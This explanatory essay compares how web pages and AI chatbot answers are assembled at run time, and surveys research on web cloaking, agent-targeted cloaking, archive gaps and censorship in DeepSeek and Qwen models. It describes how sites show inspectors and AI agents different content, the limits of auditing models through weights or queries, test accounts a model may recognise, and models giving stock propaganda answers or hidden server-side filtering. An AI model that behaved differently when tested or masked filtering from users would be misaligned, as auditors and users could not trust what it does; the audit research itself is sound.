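# Where an AI system's behaviour is decided: server-side and client-side assembly, and what inspecting the model weights misses

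## How a web page and an AI answer are put together at run time

Many web pages are put together by a program when somebody asks for them, either on the website's own computer (the server) or in the visitor's browser (the client). AI chatbots produce answers in a similar way. When a request comes in, the company that runs the chatbot (its operator) produces the answer by combining a trained model with instructions, documents, records about the user, and other software.

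A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, which a developer can save to a file and give away. They determine how probable each next piece of text is in a given context. The context is all the text the model receives before it answers, whoever supplied it. Assembly is everything that happens at run time to build the context, choose the model, call tools and filter or replace the answer. It can be server-side, in a program on the operator's machines that outsiders cannot read, or client-side, in a program on the user's device that the user can examine.

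An inspector usually starts from a file that somebody hands over, such as a web page's source or a model's weights. If what users get is assembled later, the file may be a poor guide to it. How poor depends on the steps in between, which are easier to see on the web than in an AI system.

### A shop page built in three ways

Suppose Ana opens an online shop's page for a kettle. She has logged in and has bought tea there before, and the shop would like to greet her by name and suggest a teapot. Her browser sends the server the page's address and a cookie, a small piece of stored data that lets the server recognise her session. The server sends back HTML, the text format in which browsers receive pages.

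On a static site, the server finds the file for the kettle page and sends it unchanged. MDN's *Client-server overview*, from a documentation site for web developers, notes that such a server sends the same response regardless of the cookie or other data in the request. So Ana gets the same page as everyone else, with no greeting and no teapot. The shop needs a separate file for each product, and adding a "related products" box means changing every page. web.dev's *Rendering on the Web* (2019), a guide that draws on the Chrome team's work with large sites, gives personalised pages as its example of a request that static files handle badly.

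A server-side page starts from the same request, but the web server compares the address with a list of patterns and passes the request to a program. The program reads the product number from the address and Ana's identity from the cookie, then looks up the kettle's price, Ana's name and her past orders in a database. It puts these into the placeholders of a template (a page with gaps in it) and sends back the finished HTML. The browser then makes separate requests for pictures and style sheets, which are usually static files even here. In Django, a toolkit for writing such programs, the data that fills the template is called the "context". MDN's *Introduction to the server side* gives Amazon as an example of a company that works this way, building search results and suggesting products from a customer's buying habits.

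In the third method, the browser assembles the page. The server sends Ana a nearly empty page and a script in JavaScript, the programming language that browsers run. The script runs on Ana's machine, fetches her name and the kettle's price as raw data, and writes them into the Document Object Model (DOM), the copy of the page that the browser holds in memory. Many sites mix the methods. According to web.dev, Netflix builds its fairly static landing pages on the server and loads scripts in advance for its more interactive pages.

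### What an inspector can see of the page

Someone who wants to find out why Ana's page has a teapot on it can view the page's code in the browser in two ways. Google's *View the rendered source for a page* explains that "show source" typically gives only the code the server returned, before any scripts ran, whereas the Inspect command gives the page's HTML after they ran. text/plain's *view source* (2021) makes the same distinction, noting that the Elements tab of the browser's developer tools shows the current state of the DOM, including any changes JavaScript has made.

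Neither view shows the program on the server. PHP is a language for writing such programs. *What is PHP and what can it do?*, a page in the PHP manual, explains that the client receives the results of the script but would not know what the underlying code was. If an administrator has PHP process every HTML file on the server, users have no way to tell that PHP is there. A slide in *Web 2.0 and PHP 5* demonstrates this with a file containing a one-line script that prints "Hello World". "View source" shows those words but not the script.

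| How the shop builds the page | "View source" | Rendered page | Server's code and database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static file | The whole page | The same, unless it contains scripts | Nothing more that shapes the page |
| Server-side | Ana's finished page, teapot included | Much the same | The template, and the rule that chose the teapot |
| Client-side | A nearly empty page and its scripts | The greeting and the teapot | Ana's data, and the rule too if the server does the choosing |

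The last row matters most for AI. The inspector can read a client-side page's whole script and may still find nothing about teapots except an instruction to request a suggestion from the server and display it.

How often the two browser views, raw HTML and rendered page, differ depends on which part of the page is compared. HTTP Archive's *SEO* (2025), a survey of pages across the web, checked the canonical tag, which gives search engines a page's preferred address. In about 2% of cases, the tag was missing from the raw HTML but present after rendering. Site owners have good reason to put that tag in the raw HTML, so the figure is weak evidence of how often other content appears only after rendering.

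Time is a further difficulty. Roy Fielding's *Representational State Transfer (REST)* (2000), an account of the principles behind the web's architecture, defines a resource (the thing an address refers to) as a function of time: for each moment t it yields a set of values. The address for "today's weather in Los Angeles" keeps its meaning while its content changes daily. Fielding's other example is an academic paper. The "authors' preferred version" and the version in a conference's proceedings are two different resources, even if for a while they are the same text. An inspector who fetches both during that while will find no difference between them. Nor can the inspector tell whether the text came straight from a file or out of a program, since that remains, in Fielding's words, "hidden behind the interface". (A server can also send inspectors one page and customers another on purpose.)

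### One question to a chatbot

Ana now opens the shop's chatbot and types, "Can I still return my kettle?" The service is invented, and real ones may order the steps differently or skip some.

Her message goes to an endpoint, a network address through which people or programs use a hosted model. The shop's software first writes a system prompt into the context. This prompt holds the operator's standing instructions and comes before the user's message. Here it might contain the assistant's name, today's date and an order never to promise a refund. The AI company Anthropic's *System prompts* states that the apps for its chatbot, Claude, start every conversation with such a prompt. Updates to it do not apply to the Claude API, the interface through which developers call the model from their own programs, so the same question reaches the model in different contexts through the app and through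 the API. For current models, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, which applies only to some of the chats in which the user has turned web search off. All other chats, including every one that can search the web, use versions that are not on Anthropic's published pages. An earlier wording of *System prompts* gave the current date as an example of what the prompt supplies, so the context changed each day.

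The user's history comes next, including earlier messages and perhaps notes that the service has kept about Ana. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), an article on its programming assistant Claude Code, says that the typed message can be a small part of what Claude reads, a remark it makes about Claude generally. The rest comes from the system prompt, instruction files, memory and other sources, which do not always agree. In transcripts of its own staff's use, Anthropic found single requests that told the model both to leave documentation "as appropriate" and not to add comments. Stored history also makes a service harder to monitor. Fielding wanted each web request to contain all the information needed to understand it, partly so that a monitoring system would not have to look at anything else. A chatbot with a memory breaks that rule,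 so somebody who intercepted only Ana's question would not know what else the model was about to read.

Retrieval means fetching documents, posts or search results at run time and adding them to the context. For example, the shop's software looks up the returns policy and pastes in the relevant paragraph. If the shop changes the policy tonight, tomorrow's answer changes too, even though the weights stay the same.

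The software also chooses a model, and it may send easy questions to a cheap one. It may run a classifier, a separate model that labels a request or an answer and can cause the service to block or reroute it. When the service hands a request to a model other than the one the user selected, this is called a fallback. Ana may not notice a fallback unless the service announces it.

The software uses the weights of the chosen model only at this point, to compute a probability for each possible next piece of text. It draws one piece according to these probabilities, adds it to the text so far and repeats. This process, called sampling, is why the same context can produce different answers. The operator can adjust the probabilities without changing the weights, using a setting called temperature. Suppose two continuations have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares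 both numbers and rescales them to sum to 1, which gives about 0.94 and 0.06.

Partway through, the model may write out a tool call, such as one to look up the date of Ana's order. The call is handled by a harness, the program that runs the model in a loop, gives it tools and manages its context. The harness looks up the date, adds it to the context and runs the model again. When the answer is complete, an output filter (often another classifier) checks it and lets it through, blocks it or replaces it with a stock reply.

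Most of these steps have a fairly close relative on the web:

| Step in the chatbot | Counterpart on the web |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Fixed text in the page template |
| User history | Session data behind a cookie |
| Retrieval | Database query |
| Model choice | Matching an address to the program that handles it |
| Sampling | Filling the template, if the result were partly random |
| Tool call | Script that fetches more data and updates the page |
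| Output filter | Firewall or other intermediary that blocks or alters a response |

The comparison between a web page and an AI answer is weakest at sampling, because a model can give different answers to the same context, while a template filled with the same data normally produces the same page.

Released weights are like the JavaScript file in Ana's third page. Both are complete, and anyone who has them can run them, but the result depends on data that somebody supplies later. When a person downloads a model and runs it at home, assembly is fully client-side, since the system prompt, the documents and any filter are all on that person's machine. When a company runs the same weights behind an endpoint, they are like code on a server. A programmer can read a script to see where it requests data, but weights are a very long list of numbers, and the usual way to find out how they respond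 to a context is to run them on it.

### The formula

Write x for the request, u for the user and t for the time. The weights fix p(y | c), the probability of answer y in context c. (For a long answer this is a product: the probability of the first piece of text, times that of the second given the first, and so on.) The service fixes π(c | x, u, t), the probability that its software builds context c for that request, user and time. Before any filtering, the probability that the user gets answer y is

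P(y | x, u, t) = Σ_c π(c | x, u, t) · p(y | c)

where the sum runs over every context the software might build. Behaviour, in other words, is an average of what the model does in each context, weighted by how often the service puts it in that context. The formula holds the sampling settings fixed. If the service picks among several models, the sum has to run over models as well, and each tool call means another round, with the tool's result inside the next context.

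Take an invented model that refuses a certain kind of request 90% of the time under system prompt A and 20% of the time under system prompt B. The service uses B for 75% of these requests and A for the remainder, so the refusal rate is

0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.375, or 37.5%.

Someone with the weights and both prompts can measure the 90% and 20% refusal rates as precisely as they like, but they cannot calculate the overall rate of 37.5% without knowing that 75% of requests get prompt B, which is not recorded in the weights file. If w is the share of requests that get prompt B, the overall refusal rate is 0.9 − 0.7w, which falls from 90% to 20% as w rises from 0 to 1. The weights are therefore consistent with any rate in that range. This assumes that A and B are the only possible prompts. An operator can write a third in an afternoon, as xAI did more than once in 2025 for its chatbot Grok,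 and the range then extends to include the model's refusal rate under that prompt.

If an output filter blocks half of the model's answers, and a blocked answer counts as a refusal, the refusal rate rises from 37.5% to 37.5% + (62.5% ÷ 2) = 68.75%. This is still within the range the weights allow. A filter that blocks more than 84% of the answers would push the rate above 90%, which is higher than the model's rate under either prompt. A fallback can instead lower the rate. If the service had no filter and sent half of the refused requests to a second model that always answered, the rate would fall from 37.5% to 18.75%, below the bottom of the range.

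The same arithmetic shows when the weights alone could put a lower limit on a service's refusal rate. An average cannot fall outside the range of the numbers that go into it, so if a model refused at least 95% of the time in every context the operator could build, the service would refuse at least 95% of the time before any fallback, whatever π is. However, there are far too many possible contexts to test them all.

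How much the context matters has to be measured, and sometimes it matters little. Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 and measured no loss on its coding evaluations. Judged by those scores, p(y | c) apparently changed little despite a large change in c. But a model's coding habits can change without affecting a score for working code. Anthropic replaced an instruction to write no comments by default with one to match the comments in the surrounding code, so a count of comments might well have shown a difference.

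### What each kind of access gives

An auditor with white-box access can read and run the weights and observe the model's internal computation. The auditor can therefore measure p(y | c) for any context they think to try, and get some evidence about how the model arrives at its answers, but learns nothing about π or the filter. In the example, the auditor can measure the 90% and the 20% if someone has also provided the prompts.

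Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs and see outputs, but nothing more, so the auditor measures the finished product, including its filter. From a thousand requests to the service above, the auditor would estimate a refusal rate of about 69%, give or take 3 percentage points, but could not separate the effects of the prompts and the filter. A rate of 68.75% could come from a service that uses prompt B three-quarters of the time and filters out half of the remaining answers, or from one that uses B for about 30% of requests and has no filter. Access to the weights as well would not show which is true, because both explanations use the same refusal rates of 90% and 20%. The estimate is also specific to the accounts the auditor used and the day of the test.

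Some systems can be audited through queries alone. In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), a language model with a calculator and query access carried out a complete routine audit of clinical prediction networks. It chose a reference, searched for departures from it, then measured and described them. It did not need the model file, so a vendor would not have to disclose its weights for this kind of audit. However, once a person knew what kind of problem to look for, a few lines of ordinary code did as well, and the auditing model reported noise and training artefacts as faithfully as the structure the researchers had planted. A prediction network is also presumably easier to audit than a chatbot, if whoever queries it supplies the whole input and no hidden prompt is added.

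Having access to the assembly code is like being able to read the shop's server program. The code shows the prompts, the rule that sends 75% of requests to B, the sources for retrieval, the conditions for a fallback and the filter's threshold. It does not show p(y | c), so an auditor with only this code would know that B gets 75% of requests but not that B makes refusals rare. With the weights as well, the auditor could calculate the refusal rate and compare it with a black-box test. The code and weights would not be enough for a service with retrieval or memory, because the code fetches documents and user records that are stored elsewhere and change daily.

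An auditor also needs to know whether the code they inspect is the code that ran. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), a study of how AI companions describe themselves, finds that the usual documents about models and systems have no place to record whether an agent's claimed mechanisms for accumulating experience ran during a deployment. It instead audits the records that the system left at run time. These records come from the operator, and an outsider has to trust that they are complete. Attestation, a signed statement from hardware identifying the program running on a machine, would reduce that need for trust. The auditor would still have to read and test the program to find out whether it treats people well.

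## Web pages that show inspectors and visitors different things

Search engines and advertising networks check websites with crawlers, programs that fetch pages automatically. A shop that sells counterfeit handbags can send the crawler a harmless article about fashion and show its storefront to people who click on the search result. Web researchers call this cloaking and have studied it for about twenty years. It is hard to detect because legitimate pages also differ from one visitor to the next, as Ana's kettle page did.

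### Fetching one page from several positions

On a site that cloaks server-side, the rule for who sees what stays on the server, so an outsider can only request the page as different kinds of visitor and compare the results. *Cloak of Visibility* (Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues, 2016) used 11 visitor profiles. To choose them, the researchers first obtained and dissected ten cloaking programs, which sold on underground forums for between $167 and $13,188. The programs classified visitors by criteria such as their network address and the name their browser gave. One blocklist had more than 50 million addresses, including those of security companies, search engines and a few universities. An inspector working from one of those addresses might see only the harmless page.

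Each guise, or profile, combined a program with a network. The program was desktop Chrome, Chrome on an Android phone, or a simple fetcher that runs no scripts. The network was Google's own, a data centre, a home connection or a mobile carrier. Some profiles identified the system as Google's crawler, while others imitated a person who had just clicked on a search result. The system fetched every page three times under each profile, for a total of 33 visits per page.

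The repeat visits measured how much a page changes by itself. For each pair of fetches, the system compared the text, HTML structure, images, topics, screenshots and network requests. It then divided the difference between two profiles by the difference between repeat fetches under one profile. Suppose the crawler's copy of a page differs from the phone's copy by 20 on some scale. If two copies fetched by the same phone differ by 18, the page probably just changes often. If they differ by 1, the site seems to send the crawler a different page. Even that can be harmless, since many sites send phones a simpler layout. The researchers therefore trained a detector on labelled examples of cloaked and uncloaked pages.

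The detector correctly classified 95.5% of 94,946 labelled addresses. That figure slightly overstates the detector's performance because about four-fifths of the addresses were popular sites that the researchers presumed honest. The detector wrongly flagged only 0.9% of these sites, but it missed 18% of the counterfeit shops. Some of the apparent mistakes were faulty labels, because a few popular sites carried cloaked advertisements and many of the shops did not cloak. Others occurred because a page changed or a connection failed between visits.

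The team then ran the detector on 135,577 addresses from Google. It flagged 11.7% of search results for luxury goods and 4.9% of advertisements for health products and mobile software. Scammers favour these search terms, so the rates are a poor guide to the web as a whole. An earlier study that Invernizzi and colleagues cite found cloaked results in 2.2% of searches on trending topics. If the error rates from the test carried over, the true share among the luxury results would be about 13%, and the figure for advertisements would barely change. But more than one in six of the flagged advertisements would be false alarms, because nearly all the advertisements are not cloaked and the detector would wrongly flag 0.9% of those.

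The researchers also removed profiles one at a time to find how few were needed. Three kinds of browser on two networks kept false alarms fairly low but missed about twice as many cloaked pages as the full set. The researchers advised repeating this exercise regularly because cloakers adapt. As a longer-term remedy, they proposed that visitors' browsers compare what they receive with a digest of the crawler's copy, so that the inspector would no longer have to imitate a customer. However, news sites change so often that an old digest would set off false warnings. Some services now use similar browser checks on delivered code.

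### What websites send to AI agents

Cloaking can now target AI agents that read the web for their users. People who open a cloaked page may notice something odd, but someone who relies on an agent sees only its answer. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) measured how often sites treat such agents differently. In October 2026 they fetched pages from 4,705 popular sites as Chrome and under 15 other names, including ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI's software gives when it fetches a page for a user. In the main comparison, only the name changed between requests.

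Each round of requests began and ended with an ordinary Chrome fetch, with a third Chrome fetch at a random point in between. A site should treat all three alike, so the method's false-alarm rate is the share of sites where the third fetch looks "altered". The researchers set their thresholds to keep this rate at about 1%. Without this step, the comparison would have flagged 7.2% of sites by chance, about as many as it flagged for the AI agents.

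| Name sent with the request | Sites that refused | Sites that sent a different page |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome again (the control) | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| Googlebot, Google's search crawler | 21.6% | 5.3% |
| ClaudeBot, Anthropic's training crawler | 27.8% | 4.1% |

An agent that declares itself is therefore far more likely to meet a refusal than an altered page. Most of the altered pages had little to do with AI, as the row for the unknown bot indicates. The researchers estimated the part specific to AI names at 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points. After reading the suspicious passages by hand, they found only four sites that addressed AI systems in text missing from the browser's copy. Three served documentation or a preamble for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, included a bank's sponsored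 text in the page it served to AI agents but not in the pages it served to browsers or Googlebot.

Cloudflare and Akamai, two companies that deliver and protect other firms' websites, handle traffic for 49% of the sites but account for 75% of the refusals. An inspector with a complete copy of such a site's own server code might not find the rule behind a refusal. Published policy was also a poor guide to which agents a site would refuse. Sites list the crawlers they do not want in a file called robots.txt, yet 88% of the refusals to agents that fetch pages for users came from sites whose file did not exclude them. Of the sites that did exclude such an agent, 62% served it anyway, which is possible because robots.txt is a request to the crawler and does not block access.

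Chen and colleagues could send requests under an agent's name but not from its owner's network addresses, and adding more profiles would not fix this. They therefore asked Anthropic's real fetcher for 180 pages that had refused their imitation of it. It received 77% of them, so most of the refusals applied only to the imitation. Auditors of a chatbot face a similar problem because their test accounts are not customers' accounts, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. The detector found 97% of the changes that the researchers planted in test pages, but it checks only text, so it would miss a swapped picture.

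The control fetch is just as necessary when the inspector reads the page through a language model. The researchers fetched each page twice with an ordinary browser, then had six open-weight models summarise each copy and answer questions about it. Another model judged the answers to be materially different in up to 25% of comparisons, although no site had done anything to cause this. An auditor who asks a chatbot the same question from two accounts and gets different answers can therefore conclude little until each account has asked it twice.

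### Running the code that the site delivers

In client-side cloaking, the rule is inside the script that the browser downloads, so anybody can save it. But the people who write such scripts often scramble them, which makes the rule hard to read, and it has no visible effect until the script runs under the right conditions. *CrawlPhish* (Zhang, Oest and colleagues, 2021) describes a modified browser that runs a page's script along every path it can find, taking both branches of each "if" regardless of the conditions. It takes a screenshot after each path, 46 per site on average, and compares each one with the page an ordinary visit produces. If any screenshot looks clearly different, the site counts as cloaked.

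The researchers ran their system on 112,005 phishing sites, which imitate banks and other firms to steal passwords. It found client-side cloaking on 31.3% of them, and the share rose from 23.3% in 2018 to 33.7% in 2019. They also tested the system on 4,000 phishing sites they had labelled by hand, half of which used cloaking. It wrongly flagged 1.45% of the sites without cloaking and missed 1.75% of those with it. Nearly all the misses came from scripts that were still running when the 195-second time limit ran out.

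A miss rate of 1.75% is much lower than the 18% in *Cloak of Visibility*, though the numbers are not strictly comparable because the two tests used different sites and labels. There is still good reason to expect a gap, because an inspector who has the script does not have to guess which kind of visitor the site shows its hidden content to.

This method cannot inspect server-side rules. When a request failed, the crawler tried again with a different network address and browser name, and 3.7% of the sites then gave a different response. The data excludes sites whose server-side cloaking the crawler could not get past. The sites also came from lists of reported phishing pages, so the study does not measure how common cloaking is among unreported pages. Running every path shows what a page can display, but not how many real visitors see it. Similarly, the auditor in the refusal example did not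 know how often the service used each prompt.

Running every path works because a script has a limited number of "if" statements, which a program can find and override. Model weights contain no comparable list of conditions to try.

People copy client-side code, which makes it easier to inspect. Zhang and colleagues sorted the 35,067 cloaked sites into 1,128 groups of related code. Criminals often deploy pages from ready-made kits, so an inspector who understands one kit understands the browser-side part of every page made from it. *Characterizing Phishing Pages by JavaScript Capabilities* (2025) describes a system that identifies with 97% accuracy which pages share a kit, so researchers can count techniques by kit as well as by page.

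### Saved pages with parts missing

To find out what a page looked like last year, an inspector needs a saved copy. The largest public collection is the Wayback Machine, run by the Internet Archive, a non-profit library. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38% of the web pages that existed in 2013 were no longer accessible a decade later. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) estimates that the Wayback Machine has saved copies of roughly 15% of the dead pages in Pew's study. The estimate does not measure whether those copies match what visitors saw.

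Heritrix, the Internet Archive's standard crawler, downloads a page's HTML and then the files at the addresses it finds there. It does not run JavaScript. If Ana's shop builds the kettle page in the browser, Heritrix saves the nearly empty page and the script but not the price, which the script requests only when it runs.

Brunelle, Weigle and Nelson (2015), in *Archiving Deferred Representations Using a Two-Tiered Crawling Approach*, compared Heritrix, a crawler that does not run scripts, with PhantomJS, a windowless browser that does. Starting from 10,000 addresses, PhantomJS found 1.75 times as many files and other resources but was about 12 times slower. On one blog with three parts that depended on JavaScript, Heritrix missed all three and PhantomJS missed one, probably because it was still loading when PhantomJS stopped recording. Anyone who runs a page's code has to decide how long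 to wait, as the time limit in *CrawlPhish* also shows. The researchers recommended predicting which pages need a browser and using the faster crawler for the rest. This was 5.2 times faster than PhantomJS alone and found 1.8 times as many resources as Heritrix alone.

How much goes missing depends heavily on which pages are saved. Brunelle, Kelly, Weigle and colleagues (2015), in *The impact of JavaScript on archivability*, tried three archiving tools on two collections. In a collection chosen by archivists, 34.2% of pages were saved perfectly by all three tools, compared with only 4.2% of pages shared on Twitter. JavaScript caused 52.7% of the missing parts. These numbers are old, and both websites and archiving tools have changed a good deal since.

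Counting missing parts can also mislead, since a lost photograph usually matters more than a lost spacer image. Brunelle, Kelly and colleagues instead scored the damage to saved pages in *Not all mementos are created equal*. At WebCite, an archiving service, the share of missing parts stayed at about 13% between 2007 and 2014, while the damage score rose from 0.375 to 0.475.

### Pages that never existed as shown

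A saved page can also look complete and still be wrong. Archives often save a page and its images at different times. When someone opens the page later, the Wayback Machine shows the copy of each image or other part saved closest to the page's own date, whether before or after, so the result may be a combination that was never online. *Evaluating the Temporal Coherence of Archived Pages* (Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel, 2015) gives the example of a university department's home page saved on 14 May 2005, which displays images and other parts saved between nine days and 2.1 years later.

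Often this does no harm, as when a logo has not changed in years, and sometimes the dates can prove it. In one of the researchers' examples, the archive saved an image in February 2006, and the server reported that it had last changed in February 2003, so it belongs on any copy of the page from the three years in between. Pages and data that a program builds on request may come without a "last changed" date, so this test is weakest for content assembled at run time.

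The same researchers' *Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented* (2015) reports that at most 38.7% of the saved pages in their sample were consistent in time, and at most 17.9% were both consistent and complete. Ainsworth and colleagues could prove that the dates did not match in at least 5% of the pages. Many of the other pages had missing parts, or dates that were inconclusive. Filling in missing parts from other archives raised average completeness from about 76% to 80%, but made the pages less consistent.

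In April 2015, CNN began having visitors' browsers fetch most of the news on its front page from separate data files. The Internet Archive kept saving the front page many times a day but saved the data files only occasionally. Weigle, Nelson and colleagues (2023), in *Right HTML, Wrong JSON*, found almost 15,000 saved front pages, about 84% of those from the 15 months after the change, on which the stories below the main one came from data files saved more than two days before or after the page. In October 2015 the gap reached 90 days. Some copies saved almost ten months apart show the same main story.

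Readers are unlikely to notice the mismatch. CNN's front page carried no prominent date, and the Wayback Machine's list of a page's parts and their dates leaves out data files of this kind. After the archive began saving the data files more often in July 2016, only 526 of the next 154,917 copies were off by more than two days. The problem lasted longer in one collection at Archive-It, the Internet Archive's subscription service, which has copies of the front page from 2015 onwards but no data files from before June 2020, and cannot use files from other collections. Weigle and colleagues recommend saving such pages with a real browser, which requests the page and its data together, although this is too slow for whole sites.

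The same mistake is easy to make with a chatbot. Someone who runs weights released in spring with a system prompt published in autumn may be testing a combination that no user ever had. Testers need to record the date of each part and the period in which the service used them together.

Even a complete copy with the right dates can behave differently when it runs again. Goel (2023), in slides for a web-archiving conference, lists what a script's result may depend on, including the browser, the screen size, the time, the visitor's location and random numbers. *Web Execution Bundles* (2025) compares live visits with later replays of the saved files by logging which browser functions the scripts call. On sites that use Cloudflare's bot protection, the replayed scripts tended to make fewer calls, probably because they could no longer exchange data with Cloudflare's servers. Google's advertisements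 also ran differently. The paper proposes recording what the scripts do during the live visit instead of reconstructing it from the files. Such a record is good evidence about that visit, but if the site was cloaking and classified the visitor as an inspector, it shows only the harmless page.

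## DeepSeek and Qwen: open weights compared with the hosted chatbot

When a company publishes a model's weights and also runs a chatbot with that model, an outsider can ask both the same questions. If the answers differ consistently, the company is doing something at run time or using weights other than the published ones. Chinese developers offer many such pairs. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that the systems they released around the 2026 Lunar New Year were available both as downloadable open weights and through an API.

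Political questions suit this comparison. Ozerov (2026) points out in *How pro-China are Chinese models?* that China's content rules cover some political topics. A company can comply by training the model to avoid those topics, filtering its answers, or both, but only training changes the weights.

### Answers that appeared and then vanished

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek's chatbot quickly became the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store. Meyer (2025), in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, described what happened when users asked it about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, where Chinese troops killed hundreds of pro-democracy protesters in 1989. The chatbot began to type out information about the massacre, then deleted it and displayed "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope.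 Let's talk about something else." A question about the Uyghur minority in Xinjiang produced paragraphs about human rights violations, which the same message then replaced.

A model cannot remove text it has already produced, because sampling only adds text. If it apologised halfway through an answer, the earlier paragraphs would stay on the screen. Another program must have replaced the text, most likely a filter that checked the answer as it was generated. The delay fits this explanation, because a service that streams its output will show several sentences before a filter has enough text to flag.

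Inspectors rarely get such clear evidence. If DeepSeek had withheld each answer until the filter had checked it, users would have seen only the apology and could not have known whether it came from the filter or the model. The vanished text also showed that the model behind the chatbot could produce an account of the massacre in the context the service gave it.

Meyer's outlet, *Fortune*, also ran a DeepSeek model on a laptop, where no filter on DeepSeek's servers could affect it. This model answered the questions about Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. It also gave information about China's president, Xi Jinping, which the online R1 had not, but it would not say whether Xi had done anything bad. *Fortune* used a distilled version of R1, a smaller existing model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. It has eight billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights, while R1 has 671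 billion and is far too large for a laptop. Because the filter and the weights had both changed, the test could not show which change caused the different answers.

### A test with 10,030 questions

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, looked for questions that R1 censors but other developers' models answer. They call this "local censorship", meaning censorship peculiar to one developer's model. (It has nothing to do with running a model locally, on one's own machine.)

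An existing collection of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese topics was unsuitable. OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of them, because many were requests for something harmful. The researchers therefore built their own collection, starting from 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet but were archived by the news organisation China Digital Times. They used these to draw up 96 categories of sensitive people, events and subjects. GPT-4o wrote 1,164 questions about them, and the researchers searched two collections of about 85 million Twitter and Reddit posts for more. They dropped every question that any of three American models flagged as unsafe, then put the rest to R1 and kept those it censored. This left 10,030 questions, about 90% of them from Twitter and Reddit.

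R1 therefore censored 100% of the collection because of how the questions were chosen, and the paper gives no count of the questions that R1 answered normally. In a more informative second test, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions for each of the 96 categories and put all 2,880 to R1 without filtering them. R1 censored every question in 66 categories and more than 90% of the questions in 86. The rate was lower for a few subjects, such as the Great Leap Forward (67%).

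In 97.3% of the 10,030 censored cases, R1 skipped its reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China. For example, when asked about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, it answered that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times. The other 2.7% were outright refusals.

R1's censorship also depended on the language and the task. When the researchers translated the questions, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. When they asked R1 to summarise or translate the censored articles rather than answer questions about the same subjects, they saw no censorship. An auditor who tested only summaries would have missed the censorship in these weights.

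The researchers then tried the 10,030 English questions on other models:

| Model | Where it ran | Share censored |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, the general model that contributed to R1's training | Microsoft's Azure cloud | 13.4% |
| Six distilled versions of R1 | The researchers' own choice of hardware | 0.15% to 0.30% |
| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team | Locally | 0.13% (13 clear refusals) |
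| R1-1776, a version of R1 that the company Perplexity had retrained | Perplexity's API | None |

These rates cannot be used to rank the models, because the collection contains only questions that R1 censored. It therefore excludes any question that QwQ-32B refuses but R1 answers.

The most direct comparison between weights and service is for QwQ-32B, which refused 13 questions when run locally, most of them about Tiananmen. Naseh and colleagues report that the same model was much stricter in Alibaba's official web chat. If the web chat did run the same weights, the extra censorship must have come from a system prompt, a filter or some other part of the assembly, but the researchers could not see which. They don't give a refusal rate for the web chat or say how many questions they tried there, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size. Asking each version the same questions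 repeatedly would also have shown how much the answers vary by chance, as the repeated Chrome fetches did for web pages.

### Errors and missing words in hosted models

DeepSeek's API is a third way to reach R1, besides the app and the downloaded weights. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) used the API in February and March 2025 for *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*. They asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on each of 646 topics from the China Digital Times archive, and added 20 topics unrelated to China for comparison.

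Twelve of the 646 requests (1.9%) produced no answer. Eight came back empty, which could have several causes. The other four returned the error "Content Exists Risk". This kind of error comes from the server's software rather than the model, so these four are good evidence of a filter outside the weights.

For another 72 topics (11.1%), R1's reasoning contained keywords from the prompt but its final answer contained none of them. This did not happen with any of the comparison topics. Qiu and colleagues suggest that covert filtering may be the cause. Training could also have taught R1 to reason about a subject and then change the subject in its answer, since it writes both as one continuous text. Running the released weights on the same 646 prompts would help distinguish between the two explanations.

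The researchers also gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. Compared with these replies, R1's actual answers often lacked words such as "government" and "transparency", and on general themes they used words like "innovation", which are common in the party newspaper *People's Daily*, more often. This is weaker evidence because V3 is a different model with its own tendencies. The words missing from R1's answers also included "review", "suggestion" and "improve", so V3 may sometimes have treated the reasoning as a draft to comment on.

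These rates are far below those in *R1dacted*, which counted censorship differently. *R1dacted* counts a slogan about Taiwan as censored, whereas Qiu and colleagues would count it as uncensored if it repeated a keyword from the prompt. This difference is a more likely explanation for the gap than the one Qiu and colleagues propose, which is that the earlier study used distilled models with stricter moderation. Naseh and colleagues got their high rates from R1 itself and found that the distilled models censored almost nothing.

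Server errors turned up again in February 2026. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, put ten questions about Taiwan to 17 models in Chinese and English. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, passed an answer only if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max failed every question. It answered some with the Chinese government's position, and for others, including "Is Taiwan a country?" and "When is Taiwan's National Day?", the API returned an error.

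Ko reached all the models through OpenRouter, an intermediary that forwards requests to various hosts and, as Ko acknowledges, may apply its own filters. The errors therefore show that a program stopped the requests, but not whose program it was. R1 also failed every question, and its reasoning included statements that Taiwan has been inseparable from China since ancient times. A filter that only blocks or replaces answers would not have written those statements, so they must have come from the weights or from an instruction hidden in the context.

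### Did the refusals disappear outside DeepSeek's service?

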